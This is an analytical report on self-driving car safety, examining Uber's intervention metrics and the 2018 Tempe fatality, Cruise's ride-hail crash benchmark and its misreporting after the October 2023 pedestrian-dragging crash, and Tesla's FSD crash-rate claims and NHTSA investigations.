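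International Business Times' *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention* describes three measures that Uber tracked: miles between all interventions, miles between "critical" interventions that prevented possible harm or damage, and miles between "bad experiences" such as harsh braking. Morris (2017) reported in Fortune that operators took over once every 0.8 miles in the week ending March 8, 2017, slightly more often than in late January. That count included takeovers for minor problems, such as a car misreading lane markings.

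A few days after Herzberg's death, The New York Times reported, citing internal documents, that Uber's cars in Arizona were struggling to go 13 miles between interventions. An Ars Technica article reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2018) compared this with 5,600 miles for Waymo and 1,250 for Cruise. Waymo's cars apparently went about 430 times as far as Uber's between interventions.

The figures in this comparison are mismatched in the same ways as those in a bad comparison of crash rates. Uber's figure came from leaked documents about Arizona, and the other two came from public filings in California. Cruise's figure covered only safety-related disengagements, whereas Uber's may have covered every intervention, as its 0.8-mile figure did. Engadget (2017) had earlier presented figures for Uber and Waymo as if California's DMV had published both. But Uber's figure of about one mile matches the leaked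 Arizona report described in BuzzFeed News' *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help*.

Even with a common definition, a developer has a lot of control over how many disengagements it records. If it tells operators to take over at the slightest doubt, its record will look worse than if it lets the cars keep driving. The NTSB, citing research by Koopman and Osyk, warned that a developer could also reduce disengagements by changing the software's threshold for handing over, which would make testing less safe. Uber's staff had a reason to want few interventions in early 2018. They hoped to give the new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, a ride without any, according to the Times report quoted by Boing Boing (2018).

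The figures are still useful, because differences in definition alone probably could not produce a 430-fold gap. At an average of 25 mph, a car that went 13 miles between interventions needed human help about every half hour. Uber's safety therefore depended heavily on its operators' attention. The improvement from one mile between interventions to 13 may have made their job harder, because people are worse at noticing failures when they are rare.

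### Six seconds on Mill Avenue

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. Uber's car, a modified Volvo XC90, approached at about 44 mph. Its sensors picked her up 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB reconstructed the sequence from the car's logs:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or action |
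|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
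| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency begins, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alarm sounds and software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | Operator turns the wheel |

Each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions. Without them it could not detect that she was moving, so it usually treated her as stationary. When a classification lasted long enough for the software to assign her a direction, it assumed she was traveling along her lane with the traffic. It could predict that someone would cross mid-block only if it had tracked that person continuously as a pedestrian. Uber knew that people crossed mid-block, since it trained operators to watch for jaywalkers and the operators routinely encountered them.

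The software classed a situation as an emergency if avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 meters per second squared, about 0.7 g, or increasing the braking faster than 5 meters per second cubed. It then delayed its response for one second to guard against false alarms, without alerting the operator. If the car could still avoid the crash within those limits after that second, it braked as hard as they allowed. If it could not, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually. It was not designed to brake hard to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

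The one-second delay was a poor design, but it probably wasn't decisive. Under Uber's limits on braking, the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking from zero, and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. The software had already lost 4.4 seconds by failing to predict Herzberg's path.

Volvo's factory emergency braking might have saved Herzberg, but Uber switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product, however, and assumed ideal sensors. The system's pedestrian function also worked only up to 43 mph, roughly the car's speed in the last second and a half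 before impact. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, got similar results when it drove a standard XC90 toward a dummy with a bicycle on a closed course. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's system on.

### The operator and the company

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down toward the bottom of the center console, where she had put the phone. She once looked away from the road for 26.5 seconds on the stretch where the crash later happened. She looked down again about six seconds before impact and looked up with one second left. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting in time to avoid the crash.

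The Uber operator's behavior also exposes a flaw in disengagement counts. An operator who isn't watching the road doesn't intervene, which makes the car look more capable. The Uber operator disengaged the software when she turned the wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact. A simple count would record Herzberg's death as one disengagement, the same as a takeover for a misread lane marking.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also called such inattention a typical result of supervising automation and criticized Uber for doing too little about it. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to log events. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Every car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video unless someone had reported a problem. Between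 April 2017 and February 2018, they still caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. Phone use at the wheel was a firing offense under Uber's rules, but the company fired only nine of the operators and retrained the rest.

Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager dedicated to assessing the risks of road testing. Six months before the crash, the unit introduced a "Head of System Safety" to journalists (Tribune-Review, 2017). He may have worked on the safety of the technology rather than the safety of the tests, but readers of the article would reasonably have assumed that someone was responsible for both.

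The NTSB also faulted Herzberg for crossing where she did, possibly with her judgment impaired by methamphetamine, and Arizona for its weak oversight.

### The earlier crashes and who knew

Uber's records listed 37 other crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, 25 times from behind. In one, the test car struck a bent post in a bicycle lane, and in another it hit a parked car after the operator swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle. In the remaining two incidents, a passing pedestrian vandalized a stopped car.

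Probably nobody outside Uber could have compiled this list. The other drivers and their insurers knew about their own collisions, and journalists found a few more. By December 2016, The Verge (2016) had reported a couple of fender benders in Pittsburgh and a car that had gone the wrong way down a one-way street. California could demand crash reports once Uber had a permit there, but Arizona had no application process for testers, and Pennsylvania had not yet issued any testing guidance. An Arizona order signed 17 days before Herzberg's death added no safety requirements specific to automated cars with a person inside. NHTSA issued its crash-reporting order three years after her death.

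Uber's total mileage is uncertain, so the list gives only a rough crash rate. According to leaked documents from March 2017, the fleet drove over 20,000 miles a week. If it averaged 20,000 to 40,000 miles a week over the 18 months, it drove roughly 1.6 to 3.1 million miles and had 12 to 24 incidents per million miles. That is several times the rate of 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in national police records, but Uber's list includes vandalism and probably minor bumps.

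Over the same distance, drivers with the national death rate would have had a 2 to 4 percent chance of killing anyone. This is a reason to suspect that Uber's cars were more dangerous than average, but one death is too few to establish a rate. Several companies were also testing, which raised the chance that at least one of them would have a fatal crash early in its testing.

Even a complete crash list would have given little warning of the Tempe death, because other drivers had caused most of the collisions. An inspector would have learned more by asking how the software handled jaywalkers, why Uber had disabled the factory automatic emergency braking, and how often anyone checked the operator videos. The NTSB recommended that Arizona review developers' plans for managing crash risk and inattentive operators before allowing tests. It also asked NHTSA to require safety self-assessments from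 developers and evaluate them. The assessments were voluntary, and by the time of the NTSB report only 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 had permits to test in California. Other companies could still test in Arizona under the same rules as Uber had.

### After the crash

Uber stopped all road testing the next day, and Arizona's governor suspended the company's testing a week later. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family that month on undisclosed terms. In March 2019 an Arizona county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

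In November 2018 Uber published a safety self-assessment and submitted it to NHTSA. The company resumed testing that December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber had also removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to soften an unavoidable crash, and stopped the software from discarding an object's history when its classification changed. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software recognized Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

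Uber set up an independent safety department and began building a formal safety management system, which the NTSB considered potentially the most valuable change in the long run. It expected to finish the system by 2024. In December 2020, Uber agreed to sell its automated-vehicle unit to Aurora, another developer, and to invest $400 million in Aurora.

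## Cruise: the million-mile comparison and the October 2023 crash

Cruise, which General Motors acquired in 2016, compared its cars with human drivers much more carefully than Tesla did. Its robotaxis were Level 4 vehicles, and by February 2023 they had driven a million miles with nobody at the wheel, according to Cruise's *One Million Driverless Miles* (2023). That spring Cruise reported that, over those miles, its cars had 54 percent fewer collisions than human drivers in a comparable environment, 92 percent fewer in which they were the "primary contributor", and 73 percent fewer with a "meaningful risk of injury".

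Cruise raised the three figures to 65, 94 and 74 percent on September 27 in its *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco* (2023). Five days later, one of its cars dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet along a San Francisco street. Cruise left the dragging out of its first accounts to journalists and regulators.

### The ride-hail benchmark

Cruise's cars had driven almost all of the million miles in San Francisco, so the company rejected the national average of one collision per 515,000 miles on the grounds that it understated how often people crash, especially in big cities. For a better benchmark, Cruise and General Motors worked with the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI) and the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute. From 2016 to 2018, the researchers collected data from instrumented cars that ride-hail drivers were using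 in San Francisco. The sample covered 5.6 million miles and left out some faster roads, such as those with speed limits above 35 mph. The researchers limited the study to the area where Cruise first planned to operate, according to UMTRI's *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human-driver benchmarks* (2023).

Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* found that human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco crashed once every 15,414 miles, or 64.9 times per million miles. That is about 20 times the national rate of crashed vehicles in police records. Much of the gap is expected, because the study's instruments recorded bumps that no driver would report and San Francisco's streets are crowded.

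Cruise's comparison avoided most of the errors that spoiled Tesla's. Cruise's cars and the human drivers both drove for ride-hailing services on similar streets in the same city, both rates counted crashed vehicles, and the human rate did not depend on crashes being reported to the police.

However, the benchmark was not independent of Cruise. The study's lead author, Carol Flannagan, acknowledged support from General Motors and Cruise. A General Motors subsidiary owned the larger fleet of cars and part of the smaller one. Cruise built the statistical model that combined the two fleets' crash counts and corrected for crashes that either set of instruments had missed. These ties don't make the rate wrong, but readers had to trust a company with a stake in the result for a modeling step that could change it.

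Cruise did not state how many of its own collisions went into each percentage, but readers can calculate the counts from the human benchmark. If humans crash 64.9 times per million miles and Cruise's cars crashed 65 percent less often, the cars had about 23 collisions in a million miles. The ranges in the table come from applying the Poisson model to Cruise's counts and treating the human rates as exact.

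| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Reduction, spring 2023 | Reduction, September 2023 | Cruise collisions implied | 95 percent range for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | 64.9 | 54% | 65% | 23 | 47 to 78% |
| Collision as primary contributor | 32.45 | 92% | 94% | 2 | 78 to 99% |
| Collision with meaningful risk of injury | 11.76 | 73% | 74% | 3 | 25 to 95% |

In the spring, Cruise had estimated the human rate at roughly one collision per 20,000 miles, or 50 per million. A 54 percent reduction from 50 also gives 23 collisions, so Cruise's cars had the same record in both versions. The reduction grew from 54 to 65 percent because the estimate of how often humans crash was higher.

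### Judgments that Cruise made itself

Cruise listed 36 collisions in its first million miles, so it must have left about 13 out of the comparison. It said its sensors could detect the tap of a hand, so it had tried to keep only collisions that the instruments in the human study would also have detected. This adjustment is reasonable, but Cruise itself decided which collisions to drop. Counting all 36 would lower the reduction to 45 percent.

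Cruise also decided which party was the primary contributor to each of its 36 collisions. It blamed its own cars for only two, according to IoT World Today's *GM’s Cruise Reveals Its Driverless Safety Record*. For the human crashes, Cruise assumed that the ride-hail driver was mainly responsible half the time and halved the human rate, rather than using a judgment about each crash.

That assumption was slightly unfavorable to Cruise. National figures show 1.8 vehicles per crash, so if exactly one driver is to blame each time, the average driver in a crash is responsible about 56 percent of the time. Cruise's count of two at-fault collisions is less certain. An outside reviewer could have blamed its cars for more, which could have reduced the 94 percent figure a great deal. But even if they had been to blame for all 23 collisions in the comparison, their at-fault rate would have been 29 percent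 below the human one.

The injury figure is the weakest of the three. The benchmark for human drivers counted crashes above a certain severity and automatically included any crash involving a pedestrian or cyclist. Five of Cruise's 36 collisions involved pedestrians, cyclists or others outside a vehicle, yet its percentage implies only three collisions with a meaningful risk of injury. Cruise said that all five people had touched a stationary car and that none reported an injury, so it may have excluded these contacts as too light for the human study to have detected. Under the rule used for human drivers, Cruise would have had between five and eight such collisions, and the reduction would have been between 32 and 57 percent.

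Cruise also claimed more than its benchmark supported when it said its cars had outperformed "the average human driver in San Francisco". The benchmark came from a study of ride-hail drivers several years earlier.

Outsiders could at least read the crash reports that California required. In Newsio (2023), a journalist reviewed 102 driverless crashes that Waymo and Cruise had reported over roughly 6 million miles. Most happened at low speed, and other drivers appeared to be at fault in a large majority. The review supports Cruise's general account, but it relied on reports the companies had written themselves.

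### The crash on October 2

Cruise later hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to reconstruct the crash and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what the company had told people about it. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), one of its state regulators. Parts of Exponent's report were blacked out.

At about 9:29 p.m., a woman was crossing Fifth Street at Market Street against the signal. She had passed through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the next one when a Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking. The impact threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which was traveling in the lane to the right at about 18 mph with no passengers. The Nissan's driver fled.

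The Cruise car hit the pedestrian 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did. Its software had tracked her correctly until the first collision but only intermittently afterward, and did not command braking until a quarter of a second before impact. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

The car stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact, stayed still for less than a tenth of a second, and then drove forward with the woman underneath. It reached 7.7 mph and dragged her about 20 feet. This was worse than Exponent would expect of an attentive human, who would have realized that something had happened and stopped to look.

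Exponent traced this to a mistake about where the car had hit her. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors that the collision software relied on detected only her raised leg, which was bent toward the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact. It was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a pedestrian, but to pull over into the outermost lane after a side impact. The car was already in that lane, but an error in its map kept the software from recognizing this.

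The software never identified that a person was under the car, although a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The car made its final stop because its left rear wheel was no longer turning at the same speed as the others, which the software treated as a fault. According to the Quinn Emanuel report, Cruise's cars could travel up to 100 feet while searching for a place to pull over.

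### What Cruise told the press and regulators

Early news reports blamed the Cruise car and did not mention the Nissan. Cruise had a short video showing that the Nissan had hit the woman first, and its staff set out to correct the story. They drafted a background note telling reporters that the Cruise car had come to a "complete stop" immediately after hitting her. Quinn Emanuel found that the staff who wrote the note did not yet know this was false.

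At 3:45 a.m., the company's director of systems integrity told colleagues in an internal chat that the car appeared to have moved with the pedestrian underneath. More than 100 people attended a 6:00 a.m. meeting that discussed the dragging, and a link to the full 45-second video went out at 6:28. Senior leaders considered correcting the company's public statement that morning but decided not to. Into the afternoon, communications staff kept giving reporters the "complete stop" line and showing them a video that ended around the moment of impact. CNBC and ABC News, among others, published the false account. Cruise kept the line in its talking points until October 13, a week after Forbes reported the dragging.

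Cruise's staff handled regulators differently, planning to play the full video and answer questions about it. Notes from a call to prepare for the NHTSA meeting described the car's movement as the "biggest issue candidly". But the video kept cutting out during the meeting, and nobody from Cruise mentioned what the regulators had missed. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 p.m. About an hour later, it filed the one-day crash report that the SGO required, but left the dragging out of the written description. Cruise repeated that description in its ten-day report and stated that there were no updates. It described the movement in a third report on November 3, after General Motors had urged it to.

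It is still disputed whether California's DMV saw the full video. Most of the Cruise employees at the October 3 meeting recalled playing it, but one agreed with the DMV that they had not. An examination of the presenter's computer did not settle this. Everyone agrees that Cruise did not tell the DMV about the dragging. Two people told Quinn Emanuel that a Cruise participant had expressed relief afterward that the regulators hadn't noticed it. According to Fortune (2024), documents Bloomberg reviewed show that Cruise told some regulators in early messages only that the car had stopped after hitting the pedestrian.

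Later that day, Cruise played the video without trouble for San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials. They noticed the second movement and asked to see it again, and Cruise answered their questions directly. The DMV eventually learned of the second movement from another government agency.

### Findings and penalties

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24 because of how the car had behaved and because Cruise had not disclosed that behavior. Cruise halted driverless service nationwide within days and recalled the software in 950 cars. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and many other leaders left by the end of the year. Cruise accepted Quinn Emanuel's conclusions and said it had failed to meet the justifiable expectations of regulators.

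| Date | Authority | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | California DMV | Suspension of driverless permits |
| June 2024 | CPUC | $112,500 settlement |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million civil penalty and at least two years of extra reporting |
| November 2024 | US Justice Department | $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

The CPUC's case concerned an October 3 phone call in which a Cruise employee left out the dragging, and the 15 days Cruise took to give the commission a fuller account. The employee said he had offered to show the video and the commission's analyst had declined, but the analyst denied receiving any offer. Cruise first proposed to pay $75,000.

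Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. It did not find enough evidence to establish that anyone had meant to mislead regulators. The firm represented both Cruise and General Motors, and it interviewed no regulators. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, observed that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about General Motors' internal discussions.

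The Justice Department took a harsher view. In *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California reported that Cruise had admitted giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The charge concerned the written report, whereas Quinn Emanuel had concentrated on the briefings.

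Cruise is unlikely to have planned to hide the dragging from NHTSA, since it had sent the agency the full video before filing the false report. Its treatment of the press is harder to excuse, because its leaders knew by the morning after the crash that the car had moved again, yet the company kept telling reporters that it had come to a complete stop.

NHTSA's *Consent Order* is more directly relevant to Cruise's safety statistics. Cruise reviewed all its earlier crash reports under the SGO and amended four others, which involved low-speed crashes without severe injuries, to add necessary details about the incident and the role of its software. The order also required Cruise to report its mileage for each ZIP code, including how its cars were operating. NHTSA thus obtained exposure data from Cruise, as part of a penalty, that it does not collect from the industry.

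### Remote staff and the end of the service

In November 2023, The New York Times reported that Cruise workers intervened to assist the cars every 2.5 to 5 miles. Vogt replied that the cars received remote assistance 2 to 4 percent of the time. Critics thought this showed that the cars were less independent than the word "driverless" implied.

The figures don't show how many crashes the remote staff prevented, if any. Unlike an Uber test operator, who could grab the wheel, Cruise's remote staff were poorly placed to prevent a collision that developed in seconds. On October 2, one of them in Arizona saw the car already pulling over, according to interview notes in the report Cruise filed. Cruise told the DMV that the car pulled over on its own and that remote staff gave input only after it stopped. Still, the million-mile record belongs to the cars and their support staff together, and it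 might not have held if Cruise had added cars faster than staff.

General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. It moved the technical work into driver assistance for private cars.

### Whether the percentages survive

Cruise's comparison covers only its first million driverless miles, which ended in February, so the October crash does not affect it. Cruise called the crash its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving. One such crash is not enough to show that its cars injured pedestrians more often than human drivers did.

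If the crash had fallen within the first million miles, the percentages would have changed little. Cruise would have counted one more collision with a risk of injury, lowering the reduction in such collisions from 74 to about 66 percent. The 94 percent figure would not have changed, because the Nissan's driver was the primary contributor. None of the three measures covers what a car does after a collision, so none would have reflected that the Cruise car drove off with a woman underneath it.

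An earlier crash had shown that assigning blame can hide a weakness in the software. In the only collision with a reported injury in the first million miles, a Cruise car was turning left when another car came through a turn-only lane at more than 40 mph in a 25 mph zone. The police held the other driver responsible, but Cruise still changed its software and issued a recall.

The false reports do more damage to Cruise's credibility, which matters more for some of the percentages than for others. The total number of collisions depended least on trusting Cruise, because federal rules at the time required it to report every crash, however slight, and most involved another driver who knew about the crash. The count of collisions in which Cruise was the primary contributor relied on the company's own accounts, and the four amended reports had originally lacked details about the software's role.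 If any of those crashes were among the 36, an outsider reading the original reports could have judged Cruise's role too leniently.

Cruise's cars probably did have fewer collisions than ride-hail drivers in the company's first million miles, but nobody outside the company could determine by how much. Their later performance is much less clear, because the September figures still covered only the first million miles, although the fleet had by then driven several times as far.

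IIHS later counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles from 2021 to 2024 but couldn't calculate a crash rate because it had no mileage data. Cruise's round figure of five million miles can't be used for this because it stops in October 2023 and doesn't separate supervised from driverless driving.

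## Tesla Full Self-Driving and robotaxis: the claim of seven to ten times safer

Tesla opened a small robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, using a version of its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software. Over the following months, Tesla's leaders said that FSD was seven to ten times safer than a human driver.

### The claims

Tesla's chief financial officer, Vaibhav Taneja, told investors in July 2025 that a car on FSD "being 10x safer" would help sales. At a shareholder meeting in November, Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, repeated the figure and Musk showed a chart with the claim "85% less crashes", Reuters reported. An 85 percent reduction means a crash rate about seven times lower. Musk said Tesla would look closely at the safety statistics and then let owners text while driving, probably within a month or two. Six months later, Tesla had not allowed texting and still told owners on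 its website that FSD required active supervision.

Tesla's claim fell from ten times safer to seven because the company changed its method. The tenfold figure combined FSD with Autopilot, whose mostly highway miles made the result look better. In November Tesla began to report FSD separately. By February 2026 it had counted 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles of FSD driving in the United States and Canada, or one per 5.3 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*.

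Tesla has since raised the multiple again and now claims nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company. Motorhead adds that Tesla's own reports show FSD covering fewer miles per collision than before. If that is true over the same period, the rise from seven to nine must come from a change in the human benchmark, as it did when Cruise raised its percentages.

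### How Tesla calculates the national average

For FSD, as for Autopilot, Tesla counts crashes in which an airbag or another restraint deploys, which it calls major collisions. For the national average, Tesla divides the miles driven by all US vehicles by the number of vehicles in a federal sample of tow-away crashes, many of which set off no airbag. The national count includes vehicles that drove away from a crash if any passenger vehicle in it needed a tow, whereas the FSD count includes a Tesla only if its own restraints deployed.

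Tesla defends its use of the tow-away sample as the closest available match to its own major collisions. About 72 percent of the crashes in the main federal database of police-reported crashes involve only property damage, and another database covers only fatal crashes. Tesla also correctly compared crashed vehicles with crashed vehicles. But the tow-away sample includes crashes with airbag deployments, so Tesla could have selected matching events from it.

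Marco Benedetti of the University of Michigan, a former NHTSA statistician, used those crashes in a recount for Reuters that cut the tenfold advantage to about threefold. Two other researchers checked the calculation and agreed with it. The same correction would reduce Tesla's sevenfold claim to a little over twofold and its ninefold claim to threefold. Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions.

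The same error affects Tesla's other headline figures. In November 2025, Tesla also claimed seven times fewer minor collisions and five times fewer collisions off highways. No federal database matches its definition of a minor collision, so Tesla estimates the national rate by multiplying its national average for major collisions by the ratio of minor to major collisions among manually driven Teslas. It similarly uses data from its own fleet to split the national average between highways and other roads. If the national rate of major collisions is three times too high, every figure Tesla derives from it is also too high, so the three claims don't confirm one another.

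Phil Koopman, a specialist in autonomous-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, noticed a related inconsistency. Tesla treats its oldest cars, built before it introduced features such as automatic emergency braking, as comparable to the average American vehicle. But Koopman points out in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that away from highways, these cars go 776,000 miles between major collisions by Tesla's count, while the average vehicle goes only 505,000. Tesla owners may drive better or on safer roads, but the same gap would appear if the national count included milder crashes than Tesla's does.

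### Why three is not the true figure either

Benedetti warned that his correction did not mean FSD was three times safer than the average driver. It fixed one error, but the figure still included Autopilot and compared Teslas with much older vehicles. Koopman told Reuters that comparing them with older vehicles was like boasting that a jet is faster than a World War II bomber.

The best public evidence on FSD is Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier the company prepared for European regulators. It compares FSD with manual driving in other Teslas and, unlike the headline claims, gives the number of crashes and miles on each type of road. The figures below are major collisions per million miles in North America from January to October 2025. The last column combines all of Tesla's counts and miles.

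| | Highways | Main through roads | Busier town streets | Local streets | All roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old Teslas without active safety features | 0.64 | 1.39 | 1.48 | 2.06 | 1.18 |
| Newer Teslas, driven manually | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Teslas on FSD | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| FSD's reduction from newer Teslas | 45% | 69% | 50% | 40% | 61% |
| Share of newer Teslas' manual miles | 46% | 10% | 33% | 11% | 100% |
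| Share of FSD miles | 63% | 11% | 22% | 4% | 100% |

The national average Tesla uses is one crash per 702,000 miles, or 1.42 per million miles. Newer Teslas driven manually had a rate of 0.51, which is 2.8 times lower, and Teslas on FSD had a rate 2.5 times lower than that. Multiplying 2.8 by 2.5 gives the claimed factor of seven, but only the factor of 2.5 can be due to FSD.

Part of the 2.5-fold difference arises because FSD is used more on roads where major collisions are less frequent. On FSD's mix of roads, manually driven newer Teslas would have had about 0.39 major collisions per million miles instead of 0.51. FSD's rate was 0.20, so in Tesla's own data, FSD is associated with about half as many major collisions per mile as manual driving in a similar car on a similar class of road.

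The table also suggests that Benedetti's correction may be a little too large. Dividing the national rate by three brings it to about 0.47, slightly below the rate for newer Teslas driven manually. It would be surprising if cars almost nine years younger than average had no advantage. One possible explanation is that Tesla's count includes restraints other than airbags, which the federal airbag data may leave out.

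### How far to trust the factor of two

Tesla describes the dossier's results as "observational associations" and concedes that it could not control for weather, time of day, traffic or driving difficulty. But it calls the improvement "clear and undeniable" on its public website.

Owners could have used FSD mainly on easy trips, because manual miles in the dossier outnumber FSD miles by 13 to 1. Reuters cites research showing that drivers often avoid using such systems in complicated traffic. Koopman mentions reports that FSD switches off in sun glare, which is also dangerous for human drivers. If so, some of the riskiest moments count as manual driving. The cars may also differ, because the FSD figures cover only Teslas with the company's Hardware 4 computer, while the manual group seems to include older models.

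Tesla says its five-second window allows for the time a driver needs to notice a hazard and take over. The window can distort both sides of the comparison, because a crash ten seconds after a takeover doesn't count toward FSD's total and presumably counts toward the manual one. Nobody outside Tesla knows how many crashes fall between Tesla's five-second limit and NHTSA's 30-second one.

These effects would have to be large to wipe out the whole advantage. Tesla would need to have missed about as many FSD crashes as the 382 it counted, or manual driving on the same class of road would need to be twice as dangerous for reasons unrelated to FSD. Either is possible, given how much of Autopilot's apparent advantage disappeared when Goodall adjusted for roads. But Tesla says it spent several months checking the dossier's crash data with the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, including whether FSD was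 on. Koopman concluded from the November 2025 website figures that FSD could be more dangerous than manual driving "or not". The dossier makes it less likely that FSD is more dangerous, at least for crashes that set off restraints, but the size of any benefit remains uncertain.

Tesla's newer European figures look better for FSD but rest on very few crashes. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that between April and August 2026, customers in five countries had 12 collisions in 102.1 million kilometers on FSD, while manually driven Teslas had 627 in 1,295.7 million. Tesla presents this as 4.1 times fewer crashes, down from 5.2 times in July. Adjusting for the split between highways and other roads lowers the figure to 3.4, and with only 12 crashes, the true figure could plausibly be from about 2 to 6.5.

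In the dossier, Tesla lists the driver's ability to take over as one reason for the low crash rates and objects to judging FSD on its maneuvers alone. By that reasoning, the crash rates cannot justify letting owners text at the wheel, because texting would make them less able to take over.

Tesla's crash rates also cannot support its claim that FSD could save 32,000 lives and prevent 1.9 million injuries a year in the United States. Researchers told Reuters that the claim assumes every American vehicle, including freight trucks and motorcycles, is replaced by a Tesla on FSD that is at least seven times safer. The rates count crashes in which airbags or other restraints deployed, and Tesla publishes no death rate for FSD. Tesla says this is because its cars' automatic reports don't record whether anyone was hurt. Koopman says Tesla must report known deaths to NHTSA anyway and could get a sample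 of injury data from its own insurance business.

### NHTSA's investigations of FSD

NHTSA suspects a defect in how FSD handles poor visibility. The system relies entirely on cameras, because Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021. It is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust has degraded the cameras' view and warn the driver. On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded its investigation of about 2.4 million cars to an engineering analysis, which can lead to a recall.

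NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes of the same kind, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on June 27, 2024, and began developing an update to the detection system the next day. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

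Tesla also told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labeling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes in which FSD was engaged. The agency believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period. The concern is about reports to the regulator, but Tesla's safety statistics also depend on being able to tell whether FSD was on. The later check with the Dutch authority may have fixed this for the dossier's figures, which cover 2024 and 2025, but headline claims based on other periods have no such check.

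A civil case raised similar doubts about Tesla's records. In 2025 Tesla lost a $243 million verdict over a Florida crash in which a car on Autopilot killed a 22-year-old woman and severely injured her boyfriend. According to Koopman, Tesla said during the case that it did not have a crash report that the car had sent. Tesla has appealed the verdict.

Reuters reported that in May 2026 NHTSA had four active investigations of FSD and Autopilot, including the one into visibility. Another covers dozens of cases in which cars on FSD failed to stop for red lights or turned into oncoming traffic. Former Tesla employees who labeled video to train the software told Reuters about similar failures, including cars that did not stop for school buses and near misses with children. Reuters did not see the videos. The employees saw only the clips their managers assigned, so their accounts are evidence that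 the failures happen but not of how often.

Tesla's crash totals are rising, but without mileage they don't show whether its crash rate is rising too. In *Tesla's record month*, Lambert (2026) reported a monthly record of 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal. In November, in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) identified more deaths in federal records. These totals also combine Autopilot with FSD.

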